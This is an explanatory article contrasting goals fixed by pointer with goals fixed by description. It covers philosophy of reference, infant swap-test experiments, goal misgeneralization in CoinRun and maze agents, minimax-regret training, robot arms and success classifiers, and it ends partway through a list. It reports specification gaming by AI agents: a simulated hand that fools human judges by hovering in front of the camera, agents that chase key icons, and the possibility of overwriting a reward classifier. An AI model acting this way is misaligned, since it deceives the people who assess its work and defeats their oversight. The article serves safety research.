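# Goals fixed by pointer and goals fixed by description, and how each fails

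## Two ways to fix a goal

In artificial intelligence, a goal is whatever a system works to bring about. It always concerns some part of the world, such as the temperature at a sensor, a parcel on a doorstep, or a file on a server. A person or a training process has to tie the goal to that part of the world, and there are two common ways to do it. A *pointer goal* specifies where to look (a coordinate, a state, a memory address, an identifier, or a particular individual) and concerns whatever is there. A *description goal* specifies features, and anything that a rule or judge recognises as having those features satisfies it. The *referent* of a pointer or description is the thing in the world that it picks out.

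The two kinds of goal usually lead to the same behaviour while the world doesn't change. If the brown parcel is always on shelf four, a robot told to fetch what is on shelf four and a robot told to fetch the brown parcel do the same thing. They behave differently when somebody moves the parcel, when a second brown parcel arrives, or when the robot becomes able to change the shelf numbers or what it classifies as brown.

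### Agents, rewards and policies

An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Many of the agents in this field come from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, the *reward function*, computes a number, the *reward*, after each step. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. *Training* adjusts the policy, which is now usually a neural network, to make behaviour that earned more reward more likely. It typically aims to increase a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Some agents also have a *world-model*, an internal representation of how the world is and how it changes, which lets them predict the result of an action before taking it.

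One might look for the "goal" of such a system in at least two places: the reward function that a programmer wrote, and the tendencies that training left in the policy. These need not match. For example, if a programmer writes a reward for picking up cups, but every cup in training is on the left, the policy may learn to go left.

### The notation, and a fern

Let s be a state of the world, treated as the collection of things in it. Let a be a pointer. *Binding* is the step that turns the pointer into its referent in a given state, written Bind(a, s), and v is a function that scores the condition of whatever comes back. An agent with a pointer goal acts to make

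v(Bind(a, s))

as high as it can. For a description goal, let φ be a *recogniser*, the rule, classifier or person that decides whether something fits. The goal is met in s when

∃x ∈ s : φ(x),

that is, when there is at least one thing in s that the recogniser accepts.

In the pointer formula, the same a can yield different things in different states, and v contains no check on what kind of thing it receives. The description formula has no address, so moving things around causes no problem, but it also puts no limit on which x will do.

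The owner of a household robot wants a fern to live. The fern is in a pot by the window, and a cactus is on a shelf. For the goal "water the pot by the window", a is the spot by the window and v measures how moist the soil is. For the goal "water the fern", φ(x) is true when x looks like a fern and has moist soil. The robot uses its camera to identify ferns by the shape of their leaves.

| Situation | "Water the pot by the window" | "Water the fern" |
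|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Works. | Works. |
| Someone has swapped the pots | Fails. Bind returns the cactus, and moist soil in any pot scores well. | Works. The camera finds the fern on the shelf. |
| Someone has put a potted plastic fern on the table | Works. The real fern is still at the window. | Can fail. The plastic fern passes the leaf test, so watering it meets the goal. |
| The window spot is empty because the fern is in the kitchen | Fails. Bind returns nothing, and the robot stops or pours water on the sill. | Works, provided the robot searches the kitchen. |

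Some of these failures are worse than others. An empty spot can trigger an error message, but if the plants have been swapped or the fern is plastic, every step succeeds and the robot reports that the job is done. Combining the two instructions into "water the fern by the window" helps a little, because after a swap no plant matches and the robot can report that.

The verdicts in the table also depend on what the owner wanted. If the owner worried that afternoon sun dries out any plant at the window, then the cactus is the right plant to water after the swap. People have goals of both kinds, and Woo, Liu and Spelke (2021) give everyday examples in *Open-Minded, Not Naïve*. Someone eating spaghetti wants a fork because of what a fork is, while someone clearing a table takes whatever is on it. A diner who picks up the fork beside their own plate cares both what the object is and where it is.

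### Related lines in philosophy

Philosophers of language drew several neighbouring distinctions, and it is easy to assume that they coincide with this one. They mostly don't.

Bertrand Russell analysed a sentence of the form "the F is G" as a claim that there is exactly one F and that it is G:

∃x (F(x) ∧ ∀y (F(y) → y = x) ∧ G(x)).

The formula for a description goal omits Russell's middle clause, which requires uniqueness. Suppose the room also contains a plastic fern, which counts as a fern because the camera classifies it as one. There are now two ferns, so on Russell's analysis "the fern is moist" is false whichever pot gets the water. The engineering formula is true as soon as either one is wet. A designer could add Russell's clause as a safeguard, but then the robot would stop watering on the day the owner bought a second real fern.

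Saul Kripke's distinction concerns what an expression picks out when circumstances change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* defines a rigid designator as one that designates the same object in every possible world where that object exists, and never designates anything else. "Hesperus", a name for Venus, is rigid. "The brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" also designates Venus, but it might have designated Mars if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus. What the description designates can also change over time, so while a comet outshines Venus, the description designates the comet.

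"The pot by the window" is non-rigid, like the description of the evening sky. It designates one pot on Monday and another after the swap. A coordinate may rigidly pick out a place, but not the thing that occupies it, so a pointer goal can be non-rigid. Following a suggestion of Kripke's, philosophers often treat general terms such as "tiger" as rigid, and "fern" seems to be the same sort of word. So in the fern example, the pointer goal uses a non-rigid phrase, while the description goal uses an arguably rigid word.

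The parallel is closest for pointers to named individuals. *Kripke, Saul Aaron (1940–)* (Jubien, 1998) summarises Kripke's view that people attach a name to a thing when they introduce the name, and that later uses refer to that thing because a chain of earlier uses links them to the introduction, whether or not the thing fits a description. A numbered tag on the flowerpot imitates this, but it is fragile, because if a child moves the tag to the cactus, the robot's referent becomes the cactus.

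The last distinction is about wanting. W. V. Quine noticed that a person who wants a sloop may want a particular boat, or may merely want to stop being without one. Philosophers call the first want *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about what is said). In symbols, with W for "the owner wants it to be the case that":

- de re: ∃x W(x is watered)
- de dicto: W(∃x (x is a fern ∧ x is watered))

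The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* separates three versions of the idea, and the one based on substitution is the most useful here. In this version, a report is de re if it stays true when one phrase for a thing replaces another phrase for the same thing. Suppose the owner is attached to one plant, which came from a grandmother and happens to stand by the window. On the de re reading, "the owner wants the pot by the window watered" and "the owner wants the grandmother's plant watered" are either both true or both false. A robot that has stored only the window's coordinates can't make that substitution.

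Description goals are de dicto. Pointer goals can be de re or de dicto. A goal tied to one individual plant is de re, while a goal tied to the window spot is de dicto, since any plant in that spot will do. The English sentence "water the pot by the window" has both readings, and a listener usually guesses the right one. The engineering distinction between pointer and description goals depends on what the system looks up or checks when it acts, which the grammar of the instruction doesn't settle.

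### The swap test

Both kinds of goal predict the same behaviour in an agent's familiar surroundings, so watching it there will not reveal which kind it has. A *swap test* separates the usual object from its usual place, or one candidate target from another, to see which one the agent follows.

The classic example is an experiment on babies that the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998. Infants repeatedly watched a hand grasp the same one of two toys, a ball and a teddy bear, in the same place. The reaches continued until the infants *habituated*, which *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* explains as their looking time dropping to a level fixed in advance. Then the toys changed places. In some of the trials that followed, the hand went to the old place and took the other toy, and in the rest it went to the new place and took the old toy. Infants tend to look longer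 at what they did not expect, so looking time is a measure of surprise.

Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the other toy, even though the arm was moving along the path they had seen again and again. Five-month-olds showed a weaker form of the same pattern. The infants had apparently taken the reach to be aimed at the toy. When an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead, nine-month-olds did not show the pattern, which suggests that they were reading a goal into the person's action and weren't just keeping track of toys. (The goal in question belongs to the person reaching. Woodward tested what infants think somebody else is after.)

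Swapping the toys' places shows whether infants tie a goal to a place or to an object, but not whether they think the person wants that particular toy or any toy of its kind. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, tested this with twelve-month-olds. They first repeated Woodward's result with a doll and a toy truck. Then, out of the infants' sight, they replaced both toys with a different doll and a different truck. If the infants had tied the goal to one individual doll, they should have had no expectation, because that doll was gone. But they still looked longer when the hand reached for the toy from the other category. When the choice was between two dolls or two trucks, the infants looked about equally long at either reach, although a separate experiment had shown that infants of about that age could tell the toys apart.

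Spaepen and Spelke then kept the toys in view and slid them slowly to their new positions, in case the infants had lost track of which doll was which while a screen hid them. To the researchers' surprise, this made no difference. The goal that infants attribute at twelve months seems to be a very loose description, which fits any doll, or possibly anything with eyes and no wheels.

Younger infants, at three months, fail Woodward's test, looking equally long at both reaches. They may not see reaching as purposeful, or they may have no grounds for preferring "that toy" to "that spot" because they have seen the toy in only one place. Woo and colleagues tested this by moving the toys around before the test, with the person reaching for the same toy each time. Three-month-olds then did expect the person to keep reaching for that toy. A learner that has only ever seen an object and a place together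 has no data to tell which one is the goal. The same is true of machines, including the game-playing agents that learned to head for a location in a maze.

The infant result rests on looking time, which records surprise after the event. When researchers instead track where infants look *before* the hand arrives, the result tends to change. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, found both patterns in one experiment with nine-month-olds. Looking times favoured the object, while predictive eye movements tended towards the old location. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, ran two studies in different laboratories, one with 144 infants and the other with 104 infants, toddlers and adults. Infants predicted by the path, and did not predict by the object in any of the experiments. Infants may encode both,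 with each measure drawing on a different one. Either way, the result of a swap test may depend on how the agent's behaviour is measured.

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned Woodward's procedure into a test for machine-learning models. A model watches eight short animations in which a shape moves to one of two objects, with each object staying in roughly the same area. Then the objects trade places, and the score is the share of cases in which the model finds a move to the old object less surprising than a move to the old location. Guessing would score 50%, but one model scored 26.3%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model was consistently following a wrong rule, and Gandhi and colleagues concluded that it had encoded a preference for a location. Two others scored about 48% and mostly expected the shape to go to the nearer object,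 a rule that a two-way test can easily hide. All three had seen thousands of training episodes in which a shape kept to one object wherever it lay. Machines in general don't share these models' failure. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) later presented a model built on explicit probabilistic reasoning about agents.

### Why the two kinds mix

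Binding is trivial for a memory address, because the hardware returns what is stored there, but it is hard for a physical object. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem in his 2020 essay *Pointing to a Flower*. His example is a simulation of a garden, accurate down to the molecules. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start, and a program must then keep track of that flower.

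The obvious rules for tracking the flower all fail. The program can't follow the molecules inside the boundary, because a flower replaces most of them. It can't watch the region inside the boundary, because the flower may move. It can't search for things that look like the original, because the flower may wilt and its neighbours may look just like it.

Wentworth's own proposal uses information to pick out an object's boundary. Let X be everything inside a boundary that extends through time, and Y everything far away from it. Let f(X) be a summary that keeps all the information in X relevant to Y, so that P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)). If the boundary travels with a flower, the summary can be short, because the flower's outline affects raindrops and insects but the arrangement of its inner cells makes almost no difference at a distance. If the boundary stays behind while the flower moves off, the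 flower ends up in Y. Its cells are still arranged much as they were inside the boundary, so the summary has to include that arrangement. The right boundary is therefore one for which any small shift makes the summary longer.

Wentworth had not run this on a simulated flower, and suggested waves as an easier first trial. When one reader objected that a petal is an object too, Wentworth agreed that it would have its own minimal boundary, but said the user's original drawing determines which object is meant. Another reader suspected that people do something much closer to recognising a recurring pattern. If so, even "this very flower" depends on a recogniser. Wentworth's own rule is also a criterion that a candidate must meet, though an unusually abstract one. A pointer to anything that moves and changes therefore seems to need some description inside it.

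The dependence runs the other way as well. A recogniser has to exist somewhere. The fern robot's idea of a fern is a set of numbers in a file, and "fern" means, for the robot, whatever the classifier in that file accepts. With c as the file's address, the description goal becomes

∃x ∈ s : Bind(c, s)(x),

and a pointer has reappeared inside the description. The same holds for a reward function, which is one more object in the world that something could change. So there are two ways to satisfy "water the fern" without watering a fern. One is to bring in a plastic plant that the classifier accepts. The other is to overwrite the file, after which the cactus will do.

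## Game-playing agents that learned a place instead of an object

Real agents have made the same mistake as the hypothetical policy that goes left instead of picking up cups. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) was the first to demonstrate this, using modified video games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the game with the moved coin as its example of how an AI system can draw the wrong lesson from its training.

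In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Then they put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

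A second game gave the same result. A mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese always lay in the top right corner. When the researchers moved it, the mouse went to the top right corner anyway.

These experiments are swap tests on the agent's own goal. The reward function was correct and stayed the same throughout. It set a description goal, which the agent could meet by reaching any coin, but the policy behaved as if it had a pointer goal fixed to one end of the level.

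"Place" is slightly too simple a description of what the CoinRun agent learned, though. Agents of this type have an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them, so the critic had learned something like a place. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. An actor with the critic's goal would have stopped there, but the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times that it reached the wall, so the actor had learned a direction.

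### What counts as goal misgeneralization

*Goal misgeneralization* happens when an agent, in an environment unlike the one it trained in, earns little reward because it is competently pursuing something else. An agent that gets stuck or wanders about doesn't count, because it has lost its capability. A badly written reward function causes a different problem, in which the agent scores well while doing something unwanted. The CoinRun agent scores badly even though its reward function is fine.

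To make "competently pursuing something" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did. One explanation is that the system is an agent with some reward function R:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

The other is that it is a *device*, a rule d that maps observations to actions without aiming at anything:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d).

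Each η measures how plausible a reward function or a rule is before anyone has looked at the trajectory. Each sum, or *mixture*, is therefore a weighted average of how well the explanations of that type predict τ. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted routes through a small grid. A route to the spot where the goal used to be was about eight million times as likely under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. A route that mostly wandered at random was more likely under the device mixture, and the probability that an agent had produced it was only about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in bigger environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun is based on observing the agent's behavior.

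### Why a place can be easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, the training must be varied enough to teach robust skills. Otherwise the agent memorises a sequence of moves and simply fails in a new level. Second, there must be a proxy goal R′ that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions. Which goal the agent learns then depends on whether the intended goal or the proxy is easier for the network and its training method to pick up.

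A proxy can be easier to learn because it leads to reward more often. In another game, *keys and chests*, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

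A proxy can also be easier to learn because it is simpler. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied this in an empty room of 11 by 11 squares. The cheese lay in the top left corner in a large share of the training episodes and at a random spot in the rest, so going to the cheese was always the best policy. The mouse learned this policy in stages. At first it didn't use the picture of the room, and moved up or left with equal probability wherever it and the cheese were. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. It went straight to the cheese only in the last stage.

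Elliott and colleagues measured the complexity of each policy with a quantity called the *local learning coefficient*, λ. Roughly, λ is low when many nearby settings of the network's parameters work equally well. Across 25 training runs it averaged about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. They also proved a result about an idealised learner that updates its beliefs by Bayesian rules. After n episodes, such a learner favours the policy with the smallest value of approximately

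nG + λ log n,

where G is the policy's *regret*, the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible. A simple policy 1 therefore beats a better but more complex policy 2 for as long as

n / log n < (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂).

If the cheese is rarely outside the corner, going to the corner earns almost as much reward as seeking the cheese, so G₁ − G₂ is tiny and n has to be enormous before the idealised learner favours the cheese-seeking policy. If the cheese is always in the corner, the difference is zero and more training doesn't help. Nobody has yet worked out how closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner, but the stages came in the order the formula predicts.

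### A network with both goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained maze agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the top right corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, its cheese had always been in the top right block of 5 by 5 squares. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It seems to have had both goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. A simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze correctly predicted which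 one it followed 82.4% of the time. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for walking distance, which suggests that the sight of nearby cheese triggers the pursuit.

About halfway through the network, one layer contains 128 grids of numbers, each laid out like a coarse map of the maze. In 11 of the grids, the high values are where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't work for every location, and moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too.

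The cheese-seeking part of this network is a description goal with a pointer inside it. Earlier layers detect the cheese and pass on a location, and later layers steer the agent towards whatever location they receive, even if the cheese is not there.

### Yellow lines and yellow gems

In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so the agent could not rely on position. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This agent had learned a description, but "yellow thing" and "line" fit the training equally well, so if the designer wanted lines, the agent had learned the wrong goal.

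Such agents' choices between objects can depend on the specific colours involved, not just on a general preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to study this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that when the original game shrank its images for the agent, lines vanished about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. In a simpler maze they built without this flaw, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

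Much of the explanation lies in how the agents receive colour. An image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and nothing in training favours one of these over the others. If it relies on green, it can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. On black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. These agents differed only in their *random seed*, the number that sets the network's starting values and the selection of training levels. An agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

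In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) got a different result with other objects. They trained 108 agents to reach crosses, diamonds, plusses or rings in three colours, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Some agents trained on one object and then on another, and they still preferred features of the first object after the second stage. Swapping the order could change the final preferences a good deal, so the last goal an agent trained on is not enough to predict what it will go for.

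### Varied levels, and one question to a person

The simplest repair is to break the coincidence during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and that randomizing more levels reduced it further. But the designer first has to notice the coincidence, which in CoinRun is that the coin is always on the right.

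Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to repair the goal without giving the agent any reward in the new levels. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), lets an agent look around 50 levels with moved coins. It then constructs two reward functions that both fit the original training but disagree about the new levels. One of them amounted to "get to the right-hand end" and the other to "get the coin". A cautious version of the agent pursues the average of the two. Another version shows a person one typical picture for each candidate and asks which is correct, then trains further on the chosen one. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

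| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

Raw scores can be misleading here because, as the first row shows, a player that ignores the coin still runs into it more than half the time. Standard training added less than four percentage points, and that gain may be due to better dodging. The training data fit two explanations equally well, and a single answer from a person identified the intended one. But the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and because the algorithm is proprietary, it is hard for outsiders to judge how well it would work in other games.

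### Minimax regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that automatically finds levels where pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's true reward. They call these levels *distinguishing*. A maze with the cheese in its usual corner isn't distinguishing, but moving the cheese elsewhere normally makes it so.

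Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1 and that a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. A corner-seeking policy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best policy's. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the corner-seeking policy. When 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, that policy is within 0.01 of the best average. After release, when most levels are distinguishing, it may fail nearly everywhere.

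*Minimax regret* training replaces the average with the worst case. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is expected total reward. An adversary, which is another program, chooses the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains to make even that regret low. A policy that plays every level perfectly has zero regret, so any policy within ε of the best worst case has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mix of levels. The corner-seeker can't pass, because its failures no longer disappear into an average.

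In practice the adversary keeps a store of levels. It samples new ones from the usual generator, estimates the agent's regret on each (the gap between the possible reward and the reward the agent gets), and keeps the levels where regret is highest. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is high on a rare maze with the cheese elsewhere, so that maze stays in the store. The mouse then meets it repeatedly and running to the corner stops being a good policy, so designers don't have to guess in advance which proxy the agent will learn.

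Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in three games. In *cheese in the corner*, the competing goals are an object and a place. In *cheese on a dish*, they are two objects, the cheese and a dish, which nearly always share a square in training and separate in the test. The third game is a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in the first and third games, and about 1% in cheese on a dish, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. In cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with less. The strongest combination, an adversary that also edits levels and is given the exact best score for each, succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

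The weaker versions failed in two ways. First, an adversary that could only reuse levels it had sampled had few distinguishing levels to choose from when they were extremely rare, and none when the generator never produced them. Allowing edits that could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one solved both cases. The second failure came from misjudging regret. Outside toy games, the exact best score for a level is unknown, so the practical method uses the best score the agent has achieved there. In keys and chests, an agent rarely gets a high score by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate of the best possible score was too low, and the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training.

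The theory also assumes that the reward function is correct in the unusual levels. Minimax regret can teach the mouse to follow the cheese anywhere, but only if someone has written a reward that still depends on reaching the cheese in those levels.

### Language-model agents and robot arms

A language model that navigates a maze usually receives its goal in words, so it should be less likely to fall back on a familiar place. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a marked square. Rotating the map, mirroring it, or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference. This is a milder test than CoinRun, because the researchers had not first trained the model with the goal in one spot.

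An irrelevant object did attract the model. In some grids it needed a key to open a door, and it managed this every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When there were two equally short paths and the key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The instructions had explained what keys were for, which may have been enough for the model to treat the key as valuable. The result resembles the keys and chests example, though this model had not learned the habit from being rewarded for opening chests.

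The older failure has reappeared in *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers shifted objects in simulated scenes, and the arm went to where the object had been in the training demonstrations. Two models' success rates fell to zero once the shift was large enough. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), researchers left the objects in place and changed the item named in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, but the models still tended to go for the original item. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines one explanation, that the models learn movements tied to coordinates and select which one to run based on how the scene looks.

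Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six models and found that this holds for only some of them. When the requested object traded places with another, five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old place, and the sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Then they left the scene unchanged and requested a different object. Three models went to the location of the scene's usual task, as the explanation predicts. The other three, including π0.5, mostly went to the place where the newly requested object had been in training. These three used the description in the instruction, such as "butter", to look up a coordinate.

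π0.5 does locate the moved object. Zhang and colleagues could see this in its *attention*, the weights that control which parts of the image the network connects with each word. They then blocked two routes from the instruction to the arm, one at a time. Blocking the route that runs through the image cut successful reaches from 29 in 200 (by a stricter count) to none. Blocking the direct route from words to movement raised them to 64. With the objects in their usual places, the arm still reached the target 199 times out of 200 without the direct route, so a test in familiar scenes would not have exposed the conflict.

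Their repair strengthens the first route and suppresses the second while the model runs, without retraining. On one set of tasks with moved objects, it raised the rate of correct reaches from 22.0% to 52.6% and the rate of completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. The repair adds computation to each movement, and success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. It works only if the model can match the name to the object. It didn't help with the barbecue sauce, because the model's attention barely distinguished that bottle from the other items.

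## Robots given a goal picture or a success detector

The robot arms that reached for where an object used to be had learned from demonstrations. A robot that instead learns by trial and error needs something to score its attempts. A simulator can report where every object is, but a robot working at a real table may have only a camera.

One way to get a score from a camera is to photograph the finished task and reward the robot for making the current image s resemble that picture g. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, used

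r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖,

where e is an *encoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the bars measure the distance between two such lists.

The other way is to collect examples of success, train a classifier on them, and reward the robot according to the classifier's estimated probability of success:

r(s) = log p(y = 1 | s),

where y = 1 means that the task is done.

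A goal picture gives a robot a pointer goal because it picks out one state of the world, while a success classifier gives it a description goal, with the classifier as the recogniser φ.

### Learning to reach any goal

In *goal-conditioned reinforcement learning*, the goal is an input to the policy, so one network can pursue many goals. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) also makes the goal an input to the value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The network computes V(s, g) for a state s and a goal g, and what it learns about one goal can carry over to others.

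Such an agent may never reach its goal by chance, and then it has no successes to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n switches. Each action flips one switch, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a random target pattern. A row of 40 switches has more than a trillion possible patterns, and a standard algorithm solved the task only for rows of up to 13.

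Their remedy treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at something else:

1. The agent receives a goal g and acts for one episode, passing through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T.
2. It stores every step in memory, together with g and the reward for g, which is usually −1 throughout.
3. It stores the same steps again with a different goal, such as the final state s_T, and recalculates the rewards. The last step now counts as a success.
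4. It trains on both versions.

The relabelled steps are valid data because the goal affected which actions the agent chose but not what those actions did to the world. With relabelling, the algorithm solved the 50-switch task. *GCHR* (2025) extends the method.

A goal in this scheme doesn't have to fix everything. Andrychowicz and colleagues define it by a test f_g(s), which can demand an exact state, f_g(s) = [s = g], or just one property of it. The brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Their simulated robot, which had to push a box to a target, used

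f_g(s) = [ |g − s_object| ≤ ε ],

so the box had to be within a distance ε of the target and the arm could be anywhere. This was easy to write because the simulator supplied the box's position. A photograph doesn't come with a list of which parts of it matter.

### The mug in the photograph

Suppose somebody wants a robot to put a mug on the right-hand side of a table, and photographs the mug there at noon with the robot arm out of view. The photograph has 10,000 greyscale pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The mug covers 100 pixels of brightness 0.2, and the table has brightness 0.7. The reward is minus the distance between the current image and the photograph, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences.

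| Scene | Difference from the photograph | Distance | Mug in the right place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, mug on the right | 10,000 pixels, by 0.1 each | 10.0 | Yes |
| Noon, mug on the right, arm still in view | 900 pixels, by 0.5 each | 15.0 | Yes |
| Noon, mug on the left | 200 pixels, by 0.5 each | 7.1 | No |

The failed attempt gets the best score. In the evening, no position of the mug can bring the distance from the goal picture down to zero, although switching on a lamp would reduce it. The owner wanted only one thing to be true of the mug, but the picture also specifies the lighting, the background and the position of the arm. *RoboCat* (2023), which trained a robot agent on goal images, lists lighting and the positions of irrelevant objects among the things that make such goals hard to learn from.

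An encoder reduces the problem. Nair and colleagues used one because similar situations can look very different pixel by pixel. Theirs learned by compressing images and rebuilding them, so its training favored keeping anything that takes up much of the picture, including the arm. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, object that neither the distance between pixels nor the distance between encodings captures which differences are irrelevant. If the task is to put a fork to the right of a plate, the plate can be anywhere, and a picture shows only one of the many arrangements that would work.

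The same problem arises when a robot has to put a book on a shelf with several empty slots. A goal picture has to show the book in one slot, so the robot would carry it there even if another empty slot were closer. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave their robot a classifier trained on successful placements in different slots, and the robot usually put the book in the nearest one.

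Goal pictures are still useful when a program makes a new one for each scene. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026), an image generator edits the robot's current view to show the finished task. The robot did better with these pictures than with written goals. But some generators also altered the background, and those errors built up over a series of tasks. Training a generator to change only the relevant region raised success on single tasks from 50.3% to 73.1%, close to the robot's 73.6% with real goal images.

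### Fooling a classifier, and fooling a person

A success classifier can learn to ignore the lamp and the arm if its examples vary enough. But a robot trained to maximize the classifier's score may reach states unlike any in those examples.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) tested a success detector on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to crawl to a spot three metres away. The researchers trained a classifier to tell successful states from states that a randomly moving ant had reached, then trained the ant on the classifier's output. On average, the ant finished 2.7 metres from the spot in one version of the test. In another it finished 3.9 metres away, further than where it started.

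A human judge can make the same kind of mistake. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person repeatedly watched two short clips of an agent and chose the better one. A program fitted a reward function to those choices, and the agent trained on it. This worked well for a backflip, which took about 900 choices to teach. But when the task was to grasp an object, the simulated hand stopped between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it had taken hold. The hand had met the description in use, which was effectively "looks like a grasp from this camera".

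OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. That solved this particular problem, but a designer has to discover an illusion before adding a cue against it. (Any reward computed from sensors is open to similar tricks.)

### VICE: using the robot's own states as negatives

Fu and colleagues' method, *variational inverse control with events* (VICE), keeps retraining the classifier while the robot learns:

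1. A person supplies examples of success.
2. The robot acts, and the program records what it did.
3. The classifier trains to tell the examples from the robot's recent experience, which all counts as negative.
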